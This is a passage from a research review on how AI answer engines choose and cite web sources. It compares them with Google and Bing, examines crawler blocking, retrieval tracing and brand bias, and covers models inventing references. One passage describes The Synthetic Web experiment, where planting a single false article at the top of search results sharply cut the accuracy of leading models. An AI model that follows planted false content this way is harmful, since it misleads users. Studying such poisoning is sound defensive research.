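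Analyzing all the characteristics together helps separate the effects of a site's type and its popularity. Many government sites are popular, so a simple count might show fewer government links only because the AI system used fewer popular sites.

Both AI systems were significantly less likely than search to return government and educational sites. They were also less likely to return popular sites, with the largest gap for those ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. They weren't significantly more likely to return plainly bad sites, such as those with security threats. These results only compare the AI systems with search, because the data leave out every page that none of the three systems returned.

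*Does the Citation Matter?* reports a similar pattern for health. Academic health systems and government health services appeared more often in search results, while commercial health publishers appeared more often in Overviews. But the audit compared the Overviews' full lists of sources with only the top five search results. If Google tends to rank hospitals and government agencies near the top, this mismatch could explain part of the difference.

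The AI systems also linked more to Google's own sites than ordinary search did. Overviews linked more to both google.com and YouTube, while Gemini showed a smaller increase for YouTube. Google owns YouTube but doesn't make most of its videos, and a YouTube link may lead to a university lecture or an advertisement.

The YouTube finding depends on which parts of a search page count as results. Grossman and colleagues counted about nine links per page. Xu and colleagues, who also compared AI Overviews with search, counted about 32, presumably because they included features such as video boxes. In Xu and colleagues' data, social and video platforms supplied 49.9% of search links but only 14.2% of the links in Overviews. An Overview may therefore contain a smaller share of social media and video links than the full search page, even if it links to YouTube more often than the main list of results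 does.

### Six answer engines and two search engines

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked beyond Google's products in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. They compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot with Google and Bing search, using 55,936 queries. Most were trending keywords from July and August 2025 and questions that Google suggested in response to them, and another 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

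The answer engines gave an average of 4.3 links per response, compared with 10.3 for the search engines. Of all the sites in the data, 37% appeared only in answer engines, 38% appeared in both kinds of system, and the remaining 25% appeared only in search engines.

The 37% is a share of sites, not citations, so a blog that one engine cited once counts as much as Wikipedia. It also comes from comparing six answer engines with two search engines, and adding more systems of either kind would turn up more sites. Copilot supplied nearly half of the citations listed for the answer engines. The figure is good evidence that answer engines cite many sites that Google and Bing didn't show on their first pages, but it doesn't mean that 37% of the links a user sees go to such sites.

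Comparing each response with the search results for the same query better reflects what a user sees. On average, Perplexity cited 41% of the sites on Google's first page, Copilot 18%, Gemini and ChatGPT 12% each, and Grok 5.5%. No engine cited more than about 8% of Bing's sites, including Copilot, which is part of Bing. Grok's low figure is weak evidence of which sites it tends to cite, because 82% of its responses had no links.

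In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the median site cited by ChatGPT ranked 713th in popularity, compared with 746th for Google and 2,412th for Bing. The medians for Perplexity (1,362) and AI Mode (1,809) fell between Google's and Bing's, while those for Grok (2,507), Gemini (3,805) and Copilot (3,912) ranked below both. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that answer engines, except ChatGPT, generally cite less popular sites than search engines do. The ranking covered only about half of the sites, so the medians leave out most of the obscure ones.

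### Less concentrated than search, and still concentrated

Links from all six answer engines had a lower Gini index than those from the search engines, meaning they were spread somewhat more evenly across sites. Zhang and colleagues tested these differences by repeatedly resampling the queries. Only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both Google and Bing. ChatGPT differed from Google but not from Bing, and the differences for AI Mode, Copilot and Perplexity could easily be due to chance.

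Gemini and Grok also cited the fewest sources, which could lower their Gini index even if they don't select for variety. An engine with only ten citations might cite ten different sites and get a Gini index of 0. With a million citations, large sites would have many more chances to appear repeatedly, which could raise the index.

Xu and colleagues found a larger difference between Overviews and search. The five most frequent sites received 20.0% of the links in Overviews and 47.0% on the search pages. Much of that gap probably comes from the social and video platforms that supplied half of the search links.

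Overviews were less concentrated than the search pages but still depended heavily on a few sites. Their 100 most-cited sites, out of nearly 7,500, received 57.1% of the links. The top 100 sites on the search pages received 72.3%.

Links can look much more concentrated when only news sites are counted. Suppose an engine gives 1,000 links, 200 of them to news outlets, and half of those 200 go to one news agency. The agency has 50% of the news links but only 10% of all links. The other 800 links may go to hundreds of shops, sports clubs and fan sites, making the full set look diverse. Zhang and colleagues' queries covered subjects such as entertainment and sport, so their Gini index reflects the many sites that each get few links.

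The study also analysed 2,675 news sites separately. ChatGPT leaned towards the news agencies Reuters and AP, while the search engines leaned towards CNN, *USA Today* and the conservative opinion site Townhall. An engine could link to many kinds of site and still rely on a few agencies for news. Whether that is a problem depends partly on the question, because news agencies supply many of the reports that other outlets republish.

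### Credibility

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that answer engines are no more credible than search engines. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news and media sites, and converted them to a scale from −10 to 10. The comparison leaves out most sites, because the ratings covered between 16% and 29% of the sites each answer engine cited, 18% of Google's and 9% of Bing's.

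A few ratings heavily influence the average scores for the rated sites. Wikipedia, which scored −0.9, made up 32% of all appearances of rated sites and 41% of Gemini's. Gemini had the lowest credibility scores of all the systems, but that result depends heavily on Wikipedia's debatable rating. If the raters had given Wikipedia a 5, Gemini's average would have risen by about 2.4 points.

Bing scored highest for an equally odd reason. Its own site, bing.com, scores 6.3 and made up 28% of its rated sources, and cambridge.org, which scores 8.3, made up another 9%. Together they contributed about 2.5 points to Bing's average. The data don't show that Bing's sources are better in general, or that answer engines' sources are as good as search engines'.

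Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached a more negative conclusion. They ran 11,372 English queries, with locations set to as many as 243 countries, and found that AI Overviews linked to low-credibility sources significantly more often than ordinary results did. They too used Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings covered about a fifth of the sites. Their "low credibility" group also includes sites with middling credibility ratings.

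In the audit by Xu and colleagues, Overviews had more credible sources when the comparison included the full search page. The choice of rating doesn't seem to explain the conflict, because the result also held with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings. A third measure favoured the Overviews too, and a fourth showed a small, non-significant difference in the other direction. The definition of the search page may explain more, since a full page that is half social and video links is easy to beat on credibility.

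The outcome also depends on how many search results the comparison includes. In Xu and colleagues' study, Overviews scored slightly below the top three results and further below the first result alone (0.740 versus 0.777). They scored almost the same as the top five and slightly higher than the top ten (0.730 versus 0.696).

Grossman and colleagues tested political questions by asking what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Sites with medium or low credibility ratings supplied 10.6% of the sources in search, 11.4% in Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The researchers describe both AI systems as relying on less credible sources than search. That seems fair for Gemini, but a difference of 0.8 points is weak evidence against Overviews, especially since about half of the sources had no rating. Sites with low ratings supplied under 1% of the sources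 in all three.

The change is clearer at the level of individual sites. Both AI systems cited congress.gov less often than search did. Overviews cited the *New York Times*, Politico and AP News more often, while Gemini cited more of Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, and Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia. Ratings designed for news media poorly measure the loss of an official record, so the small change in the credibility figures may hide a larger change in the kind of source cited.

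### Beyond the first page

An answer engine's sources that are missing from Google's first page might be on page two, so low overlap with the first page doesn't show how far the engine departs from Google's ranking. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* checked this by collecting Google's top 100 results. It compared Google with AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity and two versions of GPT-4o on 4,706 queries in September 2025.

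On average, 53% of the sites in an Overview were missing from Google's top ten for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. About half of the sites missing from the top ten therefore appeared further down Google's list. The rest may come from the extra queries that the system writes, which have their own search results. Half a year later, Xu and colleagues found a similar share of sites, 52%, missing from the top ten.

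The sites in Google's AI Overviews were only slightly less popular than those in its ordinary search results. The 1,000 most-visited sites made up 34% of the sites in Overviews and 38% of those in search results. The GPT-4o systems differed more from Google in the types of sites they cited, relying heavily on company sites and encyclopedias. Social media and forums supplied up to 35% of Google's results but few of the GPT-4o systems' sources. One version of GPT-4o could answer without searching and usually did, so its near-zero overlap with Google's results is mostly due to how few links it gave.

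Aral and colleagues, however, found that Overviews linked to the 1,000 most-visited sites more often than search did. They used a different ranking, based on how often devices look up a web address, and averaged over queries from many countries. Grossman and colleagues found a 1.3-point gap in the other direction for all links. Overviews don't seem to link to obscure sites consistently more often than search does, although Gemini's lower use of popular sites is clearer.

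*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* also shows why the two lists need to come from the same period. When the researchers repeated the queries about two months later, Google's links had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.45 with the earlier ones. For Overviews, it was 0.18, the same as Grossman and colleagues' figure for Overviews and search on the same day. If an auditor compares AI answers with search results from months earlier, changes over time could look like an effect of AI.

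### One thousand requests for rankings

Some of the lowest overlaps come from requests to rank products. Chen and colleagues, the Toronto group that compared brand, earned and social sources, sent 1,000 such requests to Google and four answer engines. They compared whole sites instead of individual pages, which makes a match more likely.

| System | Average overlap with Google's top ten | Median |
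|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% | 14.3% |

For more than half of the requests, GPT-4o and Google had no site in common. The researchers created the requests by combining 100 sentence patterns with ten topics, such as smartphones and airlines, so the sample is narrower than its size suggests. "Rank the best laptops from 1 to 10" and "Experts' ranking of the best laptops" are separate requests but probably lead to many of the same pages. The results are still consistent with Grossman and colleagues' finding that overlap is lowest for shopping.

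A separate set of 216 questions asked which of two brands was better. For three of the four engines, the overlap with Google's results was 3 to 4 percentage points higher when the brands were obscure. Fewer sites cover a specialist coffee maker than cover Nike, so the engines and Google have fewer sources to choose from.

The AI engines also cited newer pages than Google did. On consumer electronics, the median age was 62 days for Claude, 80 for GPT-4o and 90 for Perplexity, compared with 130 for Google. On cars, the engines' medians were 148 to 217 days and Google's was 493. Only 44% of Google's car pages had a detectable date, so the true gap may be different. Newer pages help more with a question about this year's phones than with one about a car's long-term reliability.

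### Is ordinary search a good standard?

All these comparisons use ordinary search as the reference point, but website owners have spent decades designing pages to rank higher in it, a practice called search engine optimisation. The self-promoting lists that Allsopp found in Google's results for software searches are one product of this practice. An answer engine that skipped those lists would overlap less with Google and have better sources. Judging whether low overlap is good or bad therefore requires checking which pages replaced the missing ones.

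Popularity is also a weak guide to reliability. Facebook is one of the most-visited sites in the world, but it scores poorly in the credibility ratings that Xu and colleagues used. A university's lawn-care pages may have few visitors but offer excellent advice. Xu and colleagues found that the sites in Overviews that didn't appear on Google's first page had slightly higher credibility scores than those that did (0.757 versus 0.724). Answer engines and ordinary search engines also linked to malicious sites at similarly low rates. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 0.23% to 0.34% of the sites each answer engine cited were malicious, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing.

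But third parties are more likely to have checked popular sites for credibility and bias, as Grossman and colleagues point out. Only 53% of the links that Xu and colleagues found outside Google's first page had a credibility rating, so the reassuring average doesn't cover the other 47%. Those could be excellent specialist sites or marketing pages.

The smaller role of government and educational sites is harder to dismiss, because it concerns who publishes the information rather than how many people visit the site. But the regression combines questions about rabies shots, where an official source is valuable, with questions about star projectors, where it's probably useless. Someone would have to run the comparison on only the questions that call for official sources to find out whether the engines left out official pages that readers needed.

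## Tracing and experiments that show where the skew arises

Comparing an answer engine's links with Google's can show that the engine cites fewer government and university sites, but not why. An engine might not link to a university's good page on lawn weeds for several reasons. The university may have told AI companies not to collect its pages. The engine's searches may never have returned the page, or they may have returned it with 25 others, from which the model chose three shops to link to. Or the model may have learned in training that one brand of weed killer is popular, and put the brand's name into its searches.

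The university could fix the first problem by editing one file. It can do much less about what a model learned in training.

### Sites that keep AI companies out

Search engines and AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically. A site's owner can state in a public file called robots.txt which crawlers may fetch which pages, though compliance is voluntary. One name an owner can block there is Google-Extended. According to Google, blocking it keeps a site's content out of the training of future Gemini models and out of the sources Gemini uses for its answers. Blocking it doesn't affect the site's ranking in ordinary search or AI Overviews' access to the site.

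Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Google Search and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries but Gemini never cited. They include the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and *Consumer Reports*. All 21 block Google-Extended, as do Facebook, Yelp, IMDb and several other large sites that Gemini never cited.

Under Google's own rule the count should be zero, which makes this cause one of the clearest in the field. Part of Gemini's lower use of popular sites therefore comes from publishers' decisions, not from any judgment about their pages. Either way, someone who asks Gemini which vacuum cleaner to buy will get a link to another site instead of the tests in *Consumer Reports*.

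The result for AI Overviews is harder to explain. In Grossman and colleagues' regression, Overviews were also significantly less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even though Google says that Overviews may use those sites. Perhaps the blocking sites share another trait that the regression leaves out, such as having paywalls.

A ban in robots.txt doesn't always keep a page out of the answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that 7.1% of the pages ChatGPT cited disallow OpenAI's search crawler, and 19.9% of those Gemini cited disallow Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search. The researchers checked the rules after collecting the answers, so some sites may have added the ban in between. A search engine can also list the address of a page it hasn't crawled.

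Blocking AI crawlers would skew the source pool most if reputable sites did it more than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones banned at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share was 23% in September 2023. Among all working sites, with or without the file, the figures are about 58% and 7%.

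But robots.txt contains only requests. Some sites go further and refuse to send pages to any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. The two groups differ much less here, with 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refusing ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers. The gap reappears for sites that refused both ClaudeBot and a second Anthropic crawler, which included 16.9% of the reputable sites and 9.8% of the misinformation sites.

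The study doesn't show that chatbots cite more misinformation as a result. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't check whether the crawlers obeyed the bans or what the AI companies did with the pages. An effect on answers is plausible, though, because many reputable sites ban both the crawlers that collect training data and those that fetch pages for answers, even though a site can ban the first kind and admit the second. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites banned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, and 45.3% banned ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks something.

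### What the engine's searches return

Part of the skew may arise when the model decides whether to search. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 80 real requests to ChatGPT and found recorded searches for 18 of the 23 commercial requests but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. Tannenbaum works for Aiso Boost, which measures how visible brands are in AI answers, and the requests cover only four fields, including travel and beauty. If the pattern holds more widely, though, it would tilt any count of ChatGPT's links towards commercial sites, because many of the questions that call for other sources would produce no links.

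*What Drives AI Citations?*, by Chen and Koudas of the University of Toronto, traces searches in the most detail. Chen and Koudas sent the same commercial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days, from late June to late September 2026, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the questions are about home internet service in the United States, and a smaller set is about software that architects, engineers and builders use to write proposals. The researchers wrote the questions for customers of a monitoring platform they run.

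The researchers then replayed the home-internet questions 13 times through the programming interfaces. For ChatGPT, this exposed the search queries and the ranked list of pages they returned. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. A model can name a brand from memory, but all 22,315 links ChatGPT gave in the replay led to pages its searches had returned.

ChatGPT typically turned a question into about four short queries. It added the current year to 23% of the queries, and in 28% it named a brand that the user hadn't mentioned. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages.

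Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for ChatGPT's own queries, although about half of them came from websites that did appear there. More surprisingly, 93% of the pages Gemini cited were also missing from the top 50, even though Gemini searches with Google. By contrast, in Grossman and colleagues' data, roughly a quarter of Gemini's links were on Google's first page. The two studies used different questions and different versions of Gemini, but these differences may not be enough to explain such a large gap.

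To find out what earns a page its citations, the researchers compared it only with other pages on the same website. A page on a famous site may collect links for reasons unrelated to what it contains. Their model is

$$y_{pw} = \alpha_w + \beta^{\top}x_{pw} + \varepsilon_{pw},$$

where $y_{pw}$ is $\log_2(1+c)$ for a page $p$ on website $w$ with $c$ citations, and $\alpha_w$ is the website's own average level. The list $x_{pw}$ has fourteen features of the page, such as its length, its age and how closely its title matches the questions.

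For ChatGPT, the page features explained 2.8% of the variation between pages on the same site. Two measures from the replay, how often the searches returned a page and how often they ranked it in the top five, explained 32%. The next table compares the two markets.

| | Home internet | Proposal software |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 651 | 55 |
| Answers from the three engines | 143,249 | 14,850 |
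| Citations | 396,188 | 71,849 |
| ChatGPT: share of first-ranked pages it cited | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| ChatGPT: share of pages ranked 11–20 it cited | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| ChatGPT: variation within sites explained by retrieval | 32% | 30% |
| ChatGPT: variation within sites explained by page features | 2.8% | 10.0% |

ChatGPT can only cite pages it retrieves, so a page that its searches return often will collect more citations. The replay that produced the 32% figure therefore partly measures the same thing one step earlier. The figure also describes differences between pages on one site, so it doesn't mean that retrieval causes 32% of a skew towards sellers, which would be a difference between sites. In the software market, the gap between 30% and 10.0% could be due to chance.

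The finding on page features is still useful because marketers sell advice about them. Across all sites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. This advantage vanished when comparing pages within the same site, which suggests that heavily cited sites use such blocks more. But on sites that didn't belong to an internet provider, a page whose title matched the questions one standard deviation better had 23.6% more citations. Companies with something to sell have the most reason to write pages that fit likely questions.

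### Sellers' share depends on how many links an engine gives

In the home-internet data, Gemini cited slightly more pages from internet providers' own sites than ChatGPT did, about 1.7 per answer compared with 1.3. These estimates multiply the providers' share of each engine's citations (17% for Gemini and 64% for ChatGPT) by the average number of pages it cited per answer (10.1 and 2.0). The providers' share was lower for Gemini because it also cited many more pages from other sources.

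These shares don't necessarily apply to other subjects. In the software market, about half of every engine's citations went to vendors' sites. An internet provider's own site is also a good source for questions about its prices and equipment.

*What Drives AI Citations?* used only small, cheap models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for the two largest engines) through programming interfaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found little overlap between the sources from websites and those from interfaces, which suggests that people who use ChatGPT's website may get quite different sources. The questions in *What Drives AI Citations?* were also all in English and about the US market.

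### Which of the retrieved pages get a link

ChatGPT mostly cited pages from the top of its own ranked list. Among pages at the same rank, the odds of a citation were 1.71 times as high for brands' pages as for others, but 0.54 times as high for list pages, 0.34 for comparison pages and 0.30 for Reddit threads.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Suppose an ordinary page at some rank has a 12% chance of being linked. Its odds are 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136. A brand page at the same rank has 1.71 times those odds, or about 0.233, which is a chance of about 19%. A Reddit thread at that rank has a chance of about 4%.

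With those two chances, if ChatGPT retrieved equal numbers of brand pages and Reddit threads at that rank, about 83% of the resulting links would go to brands. An auditor who saw only the links would wrongly conclude that the engine had retrieved very little from Reddit. Cited links are thus a biased sample of the pages the engine retrieves, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, published search logs for about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models visited a median of ten pages per answer and did not link to a median of five of them. The gap between visited and cited pages was 76% larger for shopping and other commercial questions than for the rest, so the links omit more of the visited pages on the questions where a commercial skew matters most.

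The same logs show almost no gap for OpenAI's models, probably because OpenAI lists few pages that the models read but didn't cite. About 7% of those models' links led to pages missing from the log. Gemini gave no links in 92% of its answers, so an audit of its links would have covered only the other 8%, which may be unusual. These models are long out of date, but this kind of analysis still depends on what each company chooses to log, and so does the replay of ChatGPT.

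### Changing the order and the names

ChatGPT might cite first-ranked pages because they are better or merely because it reads them first. In an experiment to test this, search was switched off and the models were shown eight real sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a given source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it 57–59% of the time, whatever its position. Order therefore explains part of ChatGPT's preference for the top of its list, although the original ranking still predicted citations when the order was random.

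A second experiment tested whether brand and publisher names affect the models' choices. The models picked the top three of five products from descriptions of equal length, each with an excerpt from an independent publisher. The researchers hid or revealed the brand names and the publisher names separately, then compared how much the top three changed with how much it changed between two identical requests.

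Revealing the brands changed the results 2.1 times as much as repetition did for ChatGPT's model and 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. Revealing the publishers' names had a smaller effect, 1.3 and 1.6 times that of repetition. With ChatGPT's model, the cable company Spectrum reached the top three 33 percentage points less often once its name appeared, and Google Fiber 12 points more often. Even with a note in the request that the names were random, the same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

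The models here ranked products instead of choosing links, so the small effect of publishers' names doesn't prove that an engine ignores who published a page. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) let 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers, whereas earlier experiments, such as *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), had shown models the same content under different sources' names. It found that a source's name had a much stronger effect when the source was the place to buy or book.

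Their main difficulty was that one shop may simply have better products than another. A language model that couldn't see the sources judged which of the user's requirements each item met, and the researchers compared only items that met the same ones. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. From the results they estimated a rating $\beta_s$ for each site $s$, where 0 is the average site. When an item from the site competes with one from an average site, the model may choose only the first, only the second, or both or neither. The estimated probabilities of these outcomes are proportional to $e^{\beta_s}$, 1 and $\nu e^{\beta_s/2}$, where $\nu$ reflects how common ties are. The site's preference score is the first probability minus the second:

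$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s}-1}{e^{\beta_s}+1+\nu e^{\beta_s/2}}.$$

A score of 0.10 means the model picks the site's items 10 percentage points more often than an average site's. All 12 models favoured Walmart, with scores of 0.11 to 0.25. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half of them disfavoured Expedia, which offers much the same service.

The preferences were strong enough to override quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer and the model chose only one of the two. The worse item won 68% of the time if it came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site. With the sites reversed, it won 2% of the time. Between neutral sites it won 19% of the time. (These are medians across models and subjects.)

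Swapping the labels shows that the name itself affects which items models choose. With title and content unchanged, models chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often under a favoured shop's name than under a disfavoured one's. The effect was smaller for hotels (3 to 24 points) and papers (9 to 21 points).

Training can create such a preference. The researchers invented shops with names like Kelto and Varnis and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time between equally good products. When it appeared on the better product in half the examples, they chose that shop about half the time. This shows one way a preference could arise, but not how the commercial models acquired theirs.

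Models also seem to infer missing details from a shop's name. When a user asked for a low price and the listings didn't state a price, some models' outputs included the argument that the favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the favoured shop's advantage in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Stating the price on the page may therefore matter more for a seller with an unfamiliar name than for Walmart.

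### Brands that the model already knows

A model's memory can also affect the search itself. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, the researchers first asked each model, without search, which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. When ChatGPT's model had named a brand, it later included that brand in its searches 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. Pages from websites it had named also had 1.60 times the odds of being cited, compared with equally ranked pages from other websites.

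In the home-internet market, 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to websites that its model also named without searching. Some overlap would occur anyway, because a few large sites suit many questions. When the researchers compared the citations with the sites the model had named for a different question, the overlap was 25%.

Known brands can appear in an answer even when no cited page names them. This happened in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question hadn't named. Small software vendors were mostly missing from the model's built-in knowledge, and ChatGPT added brand names to only 3% of its queries in that market. Most vendors' names came from a first round of search results, so an independent page that named a vendor made a much larger difference than it did for a known brand.

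Tannenbaum also found that answers rarely mention a brand unless its name or website appears in the recorded searches and links. In 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini to questions that named no brand, GPT mentioned the company being tracked 2.8% of the time when neither appeared. When GPT cited the company's website but hadn't searched for its name, the rate was 49.0%. Gemini's rates were 3.8% and 58.4%. Tannenbaum describes the results as predictive, not causal. A model that associates a brand with the question may be more likely both to cite its site and to name it, even if the citation doesn't cause the mention.

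### References written from memory

Before chatbots could search the web, they could only suggest references from memory. Researchers studied this with academic papers because databases record how often each one is cited. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers. The researchers removed the details of the works cited in each introduction and asked the model to suggest references for the gaps. About 64% of the suggested references existed, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references. The bias towards highly cited papers remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

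The test itself may cause part of this lean. Only a real paper has a citation count, and a model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right. If GPT-4 tried to name obscure papers but garbled their titles, those attempts would drop out of the comparison. Where GPT-4 invented a reference, the references humans had chosen did have lower citation counts, which fits this explanation.

Later studies found the same lean toward highly cited papers with larger samples and newer models. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) found it across scientific fields in 274,951 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hid citation sentences in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models, including GPT-5.1, fill them in. Depending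 on the model, the suggested papers had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones humans chose. DeepSeek's model had both the highest ratio and the largest share of references that matched a real record (82%), so garbled references can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence on the age of references is less consistent. GPT-4o suggested more recent references than the human authors had used, while the six models in the 2026 study suggested older ones. Between 11% and 17% of those six models' sentences criticised the cited work or contrasted it with the paper's own, compared with 19% of the human-written sentences.

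*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models in four fields. The models invented between 11% and 57% of their references, and the real ones had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133. More than three-quarters of each model's real references were free to read. But Naser asked for references that were "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational", so famous papers were to be expected. The two models that invented the fewest references also had the highest median citation counts, so citing well-known papers may be an effective way to avoid inventing references.

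These results don't directly apply to an answer engine's links. An engine can link only to pages its search returns, and Gemini with search used popular websites less than Google did. A model's memory may still affect which of the retrieved pages it chooses, even when nothing on a page indicates how well known it is.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eleven models random sets of 30 real papers and letting them cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names were invented, the years shuffled, and the venues and citation counts hidden. All 120 papers used had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or a classic. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23.3–30.2% of the models' citations, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choices. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely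 favoured the same papers.

Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such concentration. The most-cited tenth of papers received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choices from the same sets. However, one expert did most of the work, and all the papers were on a single topic in machine learning. The models may also have recognised some papers from their titles and abstracts, so hiding the authors didn't necessarily hide a paper's reputation. Every paper had the same chance to be seen, yet the models still favoured some over others. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models' shared taste comes from reputations absorbed in training or from a similar idea of what a citable paper looks like.

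## Whether a skewed source pool makes answers less reliable

Too many sellers in the source pool, or too few official pages, matters most if it makes the answers worse. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. The content of an answer depends on the pages the engine found.
2. Some kinds of source are wrong more often than others, or have a stake in what the reader does next.
3. The mix of sources therefore affects how often answers are wrong. A citation check can't detect this, because it compares the answer with the page and doesn't compare the page with the facts.

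Good evidence supports the first step, but surprisingly little supports the second. The third fails if models or readers can identify and discount weak sources.

### An invented example

Suppose institutional pages are right 95% of the time and commercial pages 80% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) An engine answers each question by picking one page at random from its pool, copying it accurately and linking to it. If 60% of the pool is institutional and 40% commercial, the engine's error rate is

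$$0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.11.$$

If the mix changes to 20% institutional and 80% commercial, the error rate becomes

$$0.20 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.20 = 0.17.$$

Errors rise from 11% to 17%, yet neither version of the engine makes a single citation error.

In general, if $s_k$ is the share of source type $k$ and $e_k$ is how often that type is wrong, the error rate is

$$E = \sum_k s_k e_k.$$

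When a share $d$ of the pool moves from one source type to another, $E$ changes by $d$ times the difference between their error rates. In the example, that is 0.40 × 0.15, or 6 points. A skew therefore adds a lot of error only if the shift and the accuracy gap are both large. The Toronto group found that brands' sites made up 46% of Gemini's links on consumer electronics and 26% of Google's. With the example's invented 15-point accuracy gap, that 20-point shift would add 3 points of error.

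$E$ is a minimum only for an engine that copies whatever it finds. A model that compares several pages, or already has the right answer from its training, could do better. The calculation also assumes each type of source is equally accurate on every question, but a shift towards manufacturers' pages would probably reduce errors on questions about warranties.

The error rate also doesn't count answers that are accurate but one-sided, like the one about weed killers that drew only on sellers' pages.

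### Do answers follow their sources?

Grossman and colleagues tested how the text of an answer changes when its sources change. They made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding a question mark. For AI Overviews, the sources before and after an edit had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two runs of the same query. For Gemini, the edits made almost no difference beyond the usual variation between runs (0.50 versus 0.52).

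For each pair of queries, the researchers then measured the share of words the two answers had in common, ignoring word endings. Answers with more similar sources also had more similar text. The correlation was 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini, so source similarity statistically accounts for about 38% and 30% of the variation in text similarity.

These correlations don't show that the sources caused the text. Some questions, such as when the first mobile phone call was made, have one obvious answer and a few obvious pages to cite. The links and wording would then stay much the same even if the model ignored the pages. An engine might also have added the links after writing the answer. Shared words are also a rough measure of shared facts, since two answers can contradict each other while differing only in "safe" and "unsafe".

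Grossman and colleagues also found an error that probably came from one page. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua took place, an AI Overview said Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim. Checking only whether the post supported the statement would not have caught the error.

The boxing case suggests that one bad page can be enough to make an answer unreliable, regardless of the other sources in the pool. But it is a single example, and it involves a trending query, a type of search for which Google showed an Overview only 8.1% of the time in the study.

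*The Synthetic Web* (2026) offers stronger evidence because its researchers controlled the search results. They built a small artificial internet and placed one plausible but false article at the top of the results. Accuracy fell sharply in all six leading models they tested, even though the models could still open an unlimited number of truthful pages. The models did little extra searching, and their stated confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

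This experiment nearly settles the first step, at least for false pages at the top of the list. It doesn't show that a change in source types would have a similar effect, because the researchers deliberately wrote a false article, while a typical shop or company blog is mostly accurate about many things.

### Are some kinds of source less accurate?

To measure how often each type of source is wrong, someone would have to check the facts on a large sample of cited pages. Auditors usually label the site or look up its rating instead, which takes much less work.

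Seo and colleagues scored how well each type of source suits each subject, on a scale from 1 to 5. Government science agencies get a 5 for science. Official documentation for programming languages gets a 4 because it can lag behind what programmers do, and companies' developer guides get a 3. Manufacturers' documentation also gets a 3, since it is authoritative about the product but may leave out comparisons with others. These scores are reasonable, but they are the researchers' judgments, not measured error rates. The researchers also set a minimum score of 3 for lower-stakes subjects, however poor the source type.

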